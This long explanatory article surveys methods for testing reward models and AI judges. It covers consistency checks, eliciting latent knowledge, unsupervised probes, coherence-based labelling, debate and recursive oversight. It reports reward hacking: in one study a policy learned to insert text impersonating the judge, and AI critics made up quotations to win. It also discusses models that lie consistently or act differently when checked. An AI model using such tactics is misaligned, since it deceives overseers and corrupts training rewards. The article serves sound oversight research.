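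A developer who looked only at Mistral's average of 4.1% cyclic triples would have learned very little, because that average proves only that at least 1.4% of its judgments were wrong. Yet Mistral's ranking of the eight systems for coherence was almost unrelated to the human ranking, with a correlation of 0.07 on a scale where 1 means identical. GPT-4o-mini, with 1.4% cyclic triples, reached 0.71.

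Gupta and Kumar also tried to repair the rankings by reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove every cycle. This did not consistently bring the rankings closer to the human one, which is unsurprising because any of the three verdicts in a cycle could be the wrong one. They recommend using cycles to find the articles that need a person's attention.

### Reward models that score one answer at a time

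Most of these experiments used judge models that compare two answers. A standard reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of two answers cannot affect it. It also cannot produce a cycle, because if $r(A) > r(B)$ and $r(B) > r(C)$, then $r(A) > r(C)$. The probabilities it assigns to "A is better" and "B is better" always sum to 1, because the Bradley–Terry formula guarantees $\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z) = 1$. Such a model would pass all three checks even if it scored answers only by their length, so passing them is no evidence of good judgment.

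Paraphrase checks still work. Suppose a reward model gives an answer a score of 2 and a faithful rewording of it a score of 1. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the model assigns a 73% probability to the original being better, even though the two are equally good. If a third answer scores 1.5, the model ranks it below the original and above the rewording. Those two have the same content, so at least one of the rankings is wrong, unless all three answers are equally good. Each answer that scores between two paraphrases adds one such contradiction, so a difference in scores can be reported as a number of contradictions.

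*reWordBench* (2025) turns this check into a training method by penalizing the squared difference between a reward model's scores for an answer and its paraphrase. Reward models trained this way also became more robust to changes other than paraphrasing, which suggests that they learned more than how to pass the check. Robustness remains a problem for reward models more generally. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong reward model, was highly susceptible to several kinds of irrelevant change.

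Negation also works as a check if the evaluator applies it to the question. A reward model can score "yes" and "no" as answers to "Is 221 prime?" and then to "Is 221 composite?" If "yes" scores higher both times, one of the two rankings is wrong. The $f/2$ bound applies to such pairs of questions as it does to swapped answers. The evaluator can also check a whole against its parts, for example by correcting one of two errors in a proof and testing whether the score goes down.

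When the score serves as a training reward, changes in the score itself are worth recording as well as changes in ranking. Lukassen and colleagues found that swapped orders, fake citations, claimed majorities and emotional rewriting each moved a typical model's probability by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts without changing its verdict. A test that only counts reversed verdicts would miss these shifts, but a policy in training could exploit them.

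*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, October 2026) describes choosing a judge, without expert labels, for a small language model that coaches dental hygiene students. Five candidate judges scored 1,200 coaching responses on seven qualities. Each judge saw one response at a time, so the developers could not test whether swapping the order of two responses changed the verdict, or count cycles in the judges' preferences.

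No dental expert had graded the responses, so DeShong and colleagues instead checked whether the scores were complete and on the requested scale, how closely three locally run judges matched two commercial ones, and whether any judge favored its own model family. They also tested whether the choice between two coaching models depended on the judge. Two of the three local judges passed the comparison with the commercial judges, but the researchers acknowledge that judges that agree with each other can share the same bias.

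The study came closest to a consistency check by accident, when 35 responses hit the length limit, nearly all after running on into repeated or invented text. All five judges scored these lower than normal responses for following instructions, but GPT-6.1 Sol scored them slightly higher for completeness (0.81 against 0.78). This doesn't prove a contradiction, because the scores were for different responses. The study could have run a paraphrase check on every judge by rewording the 1,200 responses and scoring them again, without an expert's grades or a second judge.

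## Why a consistent reward model can still be wrong

A failed consistency check proves that a model made an error, but a single passed check proves very little. Passing many different checks could mean more. Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's work on aligning superhuman AI, argued this in December 2023 in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. The argument has three premises:

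1. Many alignment techniques amount to consistency checks on a model's claims.
2. A model that passes every check either tells the truth or lies very consistently, and each added check raises the minimum ability that a successful liar needs.
3. With enough checks, that minimum exceeds the ability of the best existing models.

If all three hold, a reward model that passes the checks gives correct scores. A detective who questions two suspects separately relies on the same idea, because each question makes an invented alibi harder to keep consistent.

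### What the checks compare

Leike counts many techniques as consistency checks. An evaluator can ask a model the same question in different ways, test whether its probabilities obey the laws of probability, or compare its behavior on a task with its behavior on the task's separate parts. The evaluator can also compare the model's behavior with its own critiques and explanations, or compare its claims with those of copies trained on human labels or with what researchers know about its internal workings.

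Most of these checks compare a model's outputs with each other, so they can't reveal an error that affects all the outputs in the same way. Human labels and research on the model's internal workings add outside information, which can reveal such an error but can also introduce new errors. For example, if labelers make a systematic mistake and the copies learn it, a reward model that gets those cases right will fail the check.

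Dividing reward models into truthful ones and lying ones also leaves out models that are mistaken. Lying consistently takes ability because a liar has to keep track of both the truth and the invented story, but a mistaken model needs no more ability to be consistent than a correct one does. Suppose a reward model has wrongly learned from outdated textbooks that a drug is safe during pregnancy. It will prefer answers that recommend the drug however the evaluator words or orders them, and it will assign a low probability to the claim that the drug is harmful.

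### Whether more checks are enough

Let $c_k$ be the lowest ability at which a model can pass the first $k$ checks and still give wrong verdicts. A model that passes $k+1$ checks also passes the first $k$, so

$$c_1 \le c_2 \le c_3 \le \dots$$

Adding a check never lowers the ability required to pass, but it may not raise it either. A reward model that scores one answer at a time passes the swap test and the test for cycles because of how it is built, so passing them requires no ability. The required ability can also level off as checks are added. If this happens below the ability of the model being tested, no number of further checks of the same kind will be enough.

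The ability needed to pass a check also has to increase as models improve. The 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested were already much less sensitive to the order of two answers than the 2024 judges. Some of that improvement is presumably better judgment. But once nearly every new model passes a check, it no longer helps distinguish good models from bad ones, and people have to invent harder checks.

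Leike's plan covers only models with up to about 10,000 times the effective training compute of a human-level model, a figure Leike calls a rough guess. Superintelligence would mean more than 10 billion times the compute of a human-level model. Leike is also wary of relying on a model's good behavior where nobody can check it, because a superhuman model would probably know when people were checking.

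### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a kind of model that might pass any number of checks. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and a few would make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somehow. The developers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

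People can give reliable answers only in simple cases, and two very different reporters fit those answers. A direct translator finds the diamond's location in the predictor's internal state and reports it in human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and reports that. They give the same answers when people understand what happened. If the training data contains human mistakes, the human simulator fits it better because it reproduces them. If the diamond has been stolen but the camera still shows it, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

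Christiano and colleagues considered using consistency checks to rule out the human simulator. A bad reporter would then have to look consistent on every check people can apply. They suspect that there is always some way to cheat, because otherwise consistency alone would determine what is true. In practice, several accounts of the world can be consistent, and people choose between them on other grounds, such as simplicity.

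Christiano and colleagues also compare how hard it is to cheat and to translate honestly. Looking consistent to people mostly requires a good model of people, so it may not get harder as the predictor becomes more complex. Honest translation does get harder, because there is more to translate. For a complex enough predictor, cheating could then be easier than honesty, the opposite of what Leike's third premise requires. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight" and think that some check might still make honesty much easier than cheating.

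The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* gives counterexamples to the main groups of proposals. Some proposals used consistency constraints to stop a reporter from making up answers to questions on which people are uncertain. Such constraints have no effect on facts unconnected to any other answer, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Similarly, when people think tampering is plausible, their observations fit both a safe diamond and a stolen one, so consistency doesn't determine the answer to the question they care about most, whether the diamond is safe.

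### A reward model that passes every check

The same thing can happen to a reward model. Suppose programmers compare two pieces of code that check whether a submitted password matches the stored one. Code A compares the characters one by one and stops at the first mismatch. Code B always compares all of them, which takes slightly longer. A is insecure because an attacker can measure the response time, learn how many characters were right, and guess the password one character at a time. The programmers have never heard of this attack and prefer A because it is faster and simpler.

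The reward model starts from a language model that has learned about timing attacks. Training on the programmers' choices has taught it to output the score they would agree on after careful discussion. It scores A at 2 and B at 1.

| Check | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of A and B | A scores 2 and B scores 1 both times | Pass |
| Rename the variables in A | The score stays at 2 | Pass |
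| Ask whether A is secure, then whether it is insecure | 95% and 5% | Pass |
| Ask for separate scores on correctness, speed, clarity and security | A is at least as good as B on each | Pass |
| Ask whether each line of A leaks the password, then whether A as a whole does | "No" every time | Pass |
| Ask for a reason | A does the same job with less work | Pass |

More checks of this kind wouldn't help. Let $T$ be the correct verdicts and $H$ the verdicts the programmers would settle on after removing every contradiction they could find. $T$ passes every valid check. $H$ passes every check the programmers can write and apply, because otherwise they would have noticed the contradiction and changed their minds. Their checks therefore can't distinguish a reward model that outputs $T$ from one that outputs $H$.

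People's actual verdicts are less consistent than $H$, so a model that copied hasty labels would repeat their contradictions and fail many checks. Consistency checks can also change what people believe. A programmer might ask whether A takes longer when more characters are right, and then whether an attacker could learn anything from the response time. The answers "yes" and "no" contradict each other, and a programmer who sees why has more or less discovered the timing attack. $H$ then changes, and a reward model trained on the new verdicts will prefer B. Consistency checks won't reveal the flaw until somebody thinks of those questions. Measuring the response times would also reveal it, but that requires new evidence about the code, not just a comparison of the reward model's verdicts.

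### Looking for truth inside the model

The reward model in this example has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it in its score. An evaluator could try to read that knowledge from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) proposed a way to do this using only consistency. The method relies on the idea that truth satisfies logical rules that few other features of a language model satisfy. For example, a statement and its negation can't both be true.

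The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses yes-or-no questions. For "Are cats mammals?", the researchers write one text that answers "Yes" and another that answers "No", and record the activations for each. They adjust the activations so that the average "Yes" text and the average "No" text look the same, because the probe could otherwise just detect the final word. The probe is a simple formula that turns a weighted sum of activations into a probability that the text is true. If it gives the two texts probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, training minimizes the sum over all questions of

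$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+,\,p^-\}^2.$$

The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. It would also be zero for a probe that always outputs 0.5, so the other term penalizes a lack of confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that features unrelated to truth can satisfy this loss equally well. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Let $h$ be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$ has a loss of

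$$\big[h - (1-(1-h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,\,1-h\}^2 = 0,$$

which is the lowest possible. For 100 questions there are $2^{100}$ possible sets of answers. Only one is correct, but all of them can reach zero loss.

They also proved that imperfect probes have the same problem. In a version of the loss that treats "true" and "false" symmetrically, replacing $p^+$ and $p^-$ with $1-p^+$ and $1-p^-$ reverses any answer without changing the loss. These proofs show that bad probes exist, but a weighted sum of activations may be unable to represent most of them. The probe that training finds depends on which features are prominent in the activations.

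Farquhar and colleagues gave movie reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and tested whether CCS could tell positive reviews from negative ones. It did well on ordinary prompts. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes perfectly detected which word was there. In a more realistic test, the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of each review, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

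In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as someone who always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it didn't include her opinion about the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while answering well on other topics. Two other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answers here.

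One of those methods finds the direction in which the activations vary most and ignores consistency. Its answers still agreed with CCS's more often than chance would explain, so the consistency rule was probably contributing little. Farquhar and colleagues expect stronger consistency rules to have the same problem, because a language model has to represent what different people believe, and those beliefs can be consistent too. They also caution that the probe that seemed to find Alice's opinion might only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice.

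*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features by grouping similar activations and adjusting each group separately, but the most prominent feature left may still have nothing to do with knowledge. Methods that use labels work better. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes could still usually recover the right answer from the activations, and the best method used labeled examples. This suggests that models often contain the knowledge, but that consistency alone may not be enough to find it.

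### Internal coherence maximization

The best evidence in favor of consistency comes from the 2025 work in which Wen and colleagues trained a reward model without human labels. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), gives a set of labels the score

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labeled examples}) - I.$$

$P$ is the probability that a pretrained model assigns to label $y_i$ for example $x_i$ after seeing the other examples and their labels. $I$ counts contradictions, such as preferring A to B and also B to A, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm searches step by step:

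1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the pretrained model considers most likely, given the existing labels. The algorithm can also revisit old examples.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try the consistent combinations for that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ falls by $d$, keep it with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ shrinks over time.

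The last step lets the search escape bad early choices. With the default settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the start and about a 2% chance after 1,000 steps.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposing claims. The first pair is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the reverse. The second is that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Exactly one claim in each pair must be true, so four sets of labels are logically consistent. The model's concept of harmlessness links honesty with correct code, so the set that favors both scores highest. With $n$ such pairs, $2^n$ sets are logically consistent, and the choice among them depends on which labels the pretrained model associates with each other.

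The results were much better than those of CCS, even though the researchers gave CCS credit for its best layer and the better of its two possible directions:

| Task | Trained on supplied labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to math problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the better chatbot response | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

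The supplied labels for the first two tasks were correct, and those for chatbot responses came from individual people. ICM labels also worked better than labels with the same share of errors placed at random, so the models' tolerance for noise alone doesn't explain the results. Accuracy dropped only moderately when the search started with only wrong labels.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a good theoretical reason to expect coherent labels to be useful on average. Labels to which a pretrained model assigns high probability can be described briefly using what the model has already learned, and preferring short descriptions helps to avoid overfitting. But common misconceptions are also easy to predict from human writing, so a set of labels that reflects them can be both very coherent and wrong.

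ICM misses concepts that aren't prominent in the pretrained model, and it doesn't work well on long inputs. Wen and colleagues still want people to check whether the model has interpreted its instructions as intended. They considered the mutual predictability of labels the most important part of the method. Removing the logical consistency rule did little harm on the misconceptions task, but on chatbot comparisons it made the search give every example the same label nearly every time. In the discussion of their announcement, a researcher mentoring follow-up work became more skeptical that mutual predictability mattered much. Someone replicating the project found that logical consistency mattered more.

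The follow-up paper, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, showed that much simpler methods do almost as well. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues took a pretrained model's own first guesses, removed the contradictions, and trained the model on the result. On math solutions and chatbot comparisons, this nearly matched training on correct labels. They also had trouble reproducing ICM with the official code. On chatbot comparisons, its label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had labeled all 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would have required correct labels to locate it.

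Shrivastava and colleagues also found a possible leak in the misconceptions data. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government, and all the listed answers happen to be false. The consistency rule requires the algorithm to label these answers either all true or all false, so if one is obviously false, the algorithm can infer that the rest are too. This may have inflated the 90.9%.

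They warn that none of these methods should be expected to work where people hold wrong beliefs that are consistent and prominent, which is where a human simulator would go wrong. Canavan and colleagues tested something close to this by adding a character's agreement to one of two math solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2, so the damage seemed to depend on how prominent the distraction was. To reduce costs, they used a simpler method in place of ICM, so ICM might do better.

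### Judges that repeat themselves

The simplest consistency check is to ask a model the same question again, and judge models can pass it while agreeing poorly with people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro grade an AI's analysis of human rights cases. The judges agreed with each other moderately well on how thorough the analysis was (0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but their correlations with the average grades of three senior law students were only 0.16 to 0.33. The students gave nearly everything high marks, which left little variation for the judges to match, so these low correlations are weak evidence that the judges were wrong.

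*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, September 2026) had more reliable human ratings but much weaker judges. Tiwari collected 300 answers from a small GPT-2 model to questions about facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Nine people rated each answer from 0 to 100, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.967. Two locally run judge models scored every answer three times with the same rubric.

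| Judge | Same score all three times | Correlation with human ratings | Average difference from human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 27.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 18.6 points |

LLaMA was the more repeatable judge but agreed less with people. Its scores were on average 23 points higher than the human ratings, and on mathematics their correlation with those ratings was only 0.026, compared with 0.506 for Qwen. These are small, old models, so the results are weak evidence about current judges. Tiwari didn't reword the answers or test other kinds of consistency. The two judges' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.531) than either judge's did with the human ratings.

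## Recursive oversight as a test of a reward model

The programmers in the password example missed the reward model's mistake because none of them had heard of timing attacks. In recursive oversight, people judge AI output with help from AI assistants, and they oversee those assistants in the same way on easier tasks. With an assistant's help, the programmers might learn to check for timing attacks, which they couldn't learn by comparing the reward model's own verdicts.

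Developers can use the judgments people reach with AI assistants as training labels, or they can hold them out of training and count how often they overturn a finished reward model's verdicts. Most of the research is about training. The same judgments don't work well for both purposes, because a reward model trained on them learns to agree with them even where an assistant misled the people, so its later agreement is poor evidence that it is right.

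### From a score to a question a person can answer

Suppose the finished reward model scores code A, which stops comparing at the first wrong character, at 2, and scores the safer code B at 1. A test of that verdict could go like this:

1. An assistant, the critic, argues that the verdict is wrong. A's response time reveals how many characters of a guess were right.
2. Another assistant, the defender, criticizes the critique. The login library delays every reply to the same total time, so an attacker can't measure anything.
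3. The critic answers that the library added this delay in version 3, and the server runs version 2.
4. A programmer looks up which version is installed.

If it is version 2, the critique is correct and the developer records an error. If it is version 3, the critique is wrong, although a different one might still show that the verdict is mistaken. The programmer can check this without understanding timing attacks.

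However, the programmer has checked only one claim in the argument and must rely on the defender's incentives for the others. The defender is rewarded for saving the verdict, so if A's response time had nothing to do with the guess, the defender should have attacked that claim instead. This reasoning fails if the defender is too weak to find the best objection, or if both assistants make the same mistake. The test also depends on the critic mentioning response times, which it might not do if it was trained to write what programmers already find convincing.

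This exchange is a small example of debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions, each round narrows the dispute to one part of the previous round, and a person judges the last part. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar code review, which narrows from a large change to one function, then to one library call, and finally to the version of the library that runs in production.

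Recursive reward modeling applies the same idea to training. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) start with an agent $A_1$ trained on unaided human judgments. $A_1$ then helps people judge the work of a more capable agent $A_2$, which helps them judge $A_3$, and so on. Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take far too long, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, all of which are easier than writing a novel.

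People still have to decide which aspects to ask about. If nobody asks whether the dialogue is any good, training doesn't reward good dialogue, so the dialogue can get arbitrarily bad. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the list of aspects and another look for omissions.

In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike proposed using the same tools for validation. Developers would train a policy against a reward model learned from human labels, then give people the policy as an assistant and see whether they could find problems in its behavior. This works as validation as long as the findings aren't used in training. To test the reward model in particular, people would look for flaws in outputs that it had scored highly. The policy is useful as the assistant because it has whatever knowledge went into the outputs, but it also has the same blind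 spots, and training against the reward model may have taught it to overlook the flaws that people need to hear about.

### Is a critique easier to judge than an answer?

Recursive oversight assumes that judging work is easier than producing it, and that this stays true at every level. Leike reports some support for the first assumption from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Contract workers were better at judging answers than at writing them, by a margin equivalent to roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much pretraining compute.

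Leike and colleagues point out that checking an answer to a yes-or-no question is no easier than answering it, because anyone who can check whether "yes" is right can also answer the question. This is a problem for reward models because "Is A better than B?" is a yes-or-no question. They propose asking for an explanation as well, which is usually easier to check than to write. A standard reward model outputs only a number, so an assistant has to supply the explanation. People then check the assistant's reasons, which may have nothing to do with how the reward model reached its score.

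In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues ran an early trial of assisted judgment. Labelers looked for flaws in summaries that covered one aspect of a longer text. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques written by a language model. When the same model had written the summaries, unassisted labelers found something to criticize 54% of the time and assisted labelers 78% of the time. The average rating was 5.6 out of 7 without assistance and 4.9 with it.

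Some of the additional criticism was wrong. People who had written deliberately misleading summaries checked the labelers' critiques of them and judged 73% of the unaided critiques valid, compared with 71% of the assisted ones. Assisted labelers made more critiques, so valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. In a test of a reward model, each invalid critique that people accept could overturn a correct verdict.

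The trial also provides little evidence about tasks beyond human ability. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) acknowledges that people understand summaries well and need only about ten minutes to evaluate one. The assistance made them more thorough at a task they could already do.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether judging keeps getting easier at higher levels. They gave 32 college graduates 64 multiple-choice questions from each of five Chinese exams. Some people answered the questions directly. Others saw two of those answers with the reasoning behind them, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. At the next level, people saw the two answers and two critiques and did the same.

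People at higher levels can draw on more of other people's work, so their accuracy should rise even if judging doesn't get any easier. The researchers therefore also took majority votes among answers or critiques, using about the same total effort as the critique of critiques. The last column gives the better of the two votes.

| Exam | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Best vote, same effort |
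|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rises at each level, but a simple vote does nearly as well. The largest difference, on mathematics, is 4 points, or between two and three questions out of 64. Speed is better evidence that the task got easier. On the Chinese exam, people took about 18 minutes to answer a question and 10 minutes at the critique-of-critiques level, where they judged two answers and two critiques.

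People then judged the work of two AI models on questions that most of these people found too hard. The models wrote the answers and critiques, and the people read them before giving the final answer.

| Questions and model | Unaided | After AI answers | After AI critiques | After AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
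| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

In 10 of the 12 assisted cases, people were more accurate than the AI output they were judging, so they weren't just copying it. But none of the four rows shows accuracy rising at every level, and in three of them it fell at the last level. The drops are small enough to be noise, but there is no sign that a third level reliably helps.

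Wen and colleagues left out questions that a model always answered correctly or always got wrong. The questions it always got wrong matter most for a superhuman reward model, because the AI's errors there are consistent and people get no correct answer to compare them with. An experiment without people suggests that critique could fail badly on such questions. Qwen2.5-14B's critique reached the right answer 55.5% of the time when it saw one right and one wrong answer, but 1.1% of the time when both were wrong. Two more levels of critique raised the second figure only to 1.3%. Newer models are much better critics, but adding levels doesn't by itself correct an error that every input shares.

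### Checking the critic's reasons

A model trained only to give the right score can get it for the wrong reasons. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had this problem when they trained a language model to verify proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. The verifier lists the flaws it finds, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. If experts scored the proof $s$ and the verifier outputs $s'$, its reward, apart from a formatting requirement, is

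$$R = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

Suppose a proof has a fatal error in step 4, and the experts gave it a 0. A verifier that invents an error in step 2 and outputs 0 still gets the full reward of 1.

Shao and colleagues fixed this with meta-verification, a second check on whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and the researchers trained a meta-verifier to predict those grades. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade $m$:

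$$R = (1 - |s' - s|)\,m.$$

Inventing the error in step 2 now earns the verifier almost no reward if the meta-verifier detects it. The average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. However, those grades came from the meta-verifier, and training had rewarded the verifier for getting high grades from it, so the increase isn't independent evidence of better analyses.

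The two systems could also label new proofs without experts. The verifier analyzed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier voted on whether the reported flaws were real. If enough confirmed analyses gave the proof the lowest score it had received, that score became its label. If the meta-verifier confirmed no flaws, the proof counted as correct. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labeling entirely. The researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments.

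Experts also graded the final system's proofs for recent competitions. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, where the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 verification attempts. On the other problems, the system usually identified real flaws in its own proofs. This is good evidence that the verifier works on problems where experts can still check the result.

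Sixty-four passes would be harder to interpret on a problem that experts can't check. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of finding a flaw, all 64 miss it only $0.95^{64} \approx 4\%$ of the time. But if finding the flaw takes an idea that the verifier can't generate, the chance is zero each time, and the proof passes however many attempts there are.

### Debate against a policy in training

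A reward model also has to stay accurate during reward hacking, when a policy searches for outputs that the reward model scores too highly. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., August 2026) tested whether debate helps with this. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge model's verdicts serve as the reward.

The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training. The task was competition-style mathematics. In the baseline, the policy wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the judge first read a short critique written by the same policy, which was prompted to act as a critic. The judge voted eight times, and if six votes favored the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic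 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that trained on them directly.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers, which is only 2 percentage points. More importantly, when the judge worked alone, the reward kept rising after accuracy peaked and began to fall. The solver learned to add text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its solutions. A developer without correct answers would have seen only the rising reward. With a critic, accuracy held up and the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer.

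The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. One critique no longer kept its verdicts reliable, but letting the solver write a rebuttal brought accuracy almost back to the level of debate with the ordinary judge.

The critics themselves behaved less well. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, so the researchers capped them at between 50 and 150 words. One version of the prompt instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the reward favored attacking them, and late in training the critic rarely confirmed any. Against the weakened judge, it often made up quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge unless something restricts them. They also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in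 which accuracy improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

Some of the difficulty comes from asking the judge to decide whether the final answer was correct. A wrong step doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, because flawed reasoning can still lead to the right one, so the judge might have to solve the problem itself even after seeing a valid critique. The critic had trouble too. In a separate experiment, the policy could learn to recognize wrong solutions but was slow to learn how to convince the judge.

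In preliminary runs, debate with a fixed critic did no better than the judge alone, which suggests that a critic has to keep training as the policy changes. To test a finished reward model, a developer could train a critic on the policy's latest outputs but keep the critic's findings out of the policy's training. Kenton and colleagues trained the critic and the policy together, so their results don't show how well this would work.

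### How errors compound

Even when every question is easy, a long chain of them can go wrong. If each step is right 95% of the time and mistakes are independent, the chance that every step is right is

$$0.95^3 \approx 0.86 \quad\text{for three steps, and}\quad 0.95^{10} \approx 0.60 \quad\text{for ten.}$$

Two mistakes can cancel out, so the final ruling may be right slightly more often than this. Leike guessed in 2023 that the most capable models his plan covers might need two or three levels of recursion, which would keep the losses moderate.

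They could still ruin a test of a good reward model. Suppose the reward model is right 90% of the time, and the oversight process rules correctly with the same probability whether the verdict is right or wrong. Out of every 100 verdicts:

| Chance that a ruling is correct | Wrong verdicts overturned | Correct verdicts overturned | Share of overturned verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
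| 95% | 9.5 | 4.5 | 32% |
| 86% | 8.6 | 12.6 | 59% |
| 60% | 6.0 | 36.0 | 86% |

With three steps that are each 95% accurate, the process catches most of the reward model's errors but overturns more correct verdicts than incorrect ones. A developer who counted every overturned verdict as an error would estimate the reward model's error rate at 21%, when it is actually 10%.

As with labels, voting can correct independent mistakes but not shared ones. If three people answer each question independently and each is right 95% of the time, the majority is right 99.3% of the time, and all ten steps of a ten-step chain are right about 93% of the time. In the 2018 proposal, Leike and colleagues suggested using groups of agents or training agents to look for each other's mistakes, but they left open whether errors would accumulate from one generation of agents to the next.

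### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The calculation above assumes that the debaters can find the step where an argument goes wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that they often can't. When people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal error that the honest debater couldn't locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

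Prime numbers provide a simple example. Fast tests can show that a very large number is not prime without finding any of its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that such a number is prime, divide the possible factors into ten ranges, and say that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of those ten claims is false. To say which, the honest debater would have to find a factor, and for some numbers no known method can do that in a reasonable time. If the honest debater picks a range at random, it probably contains no factor, and the dishonest debater looks right.

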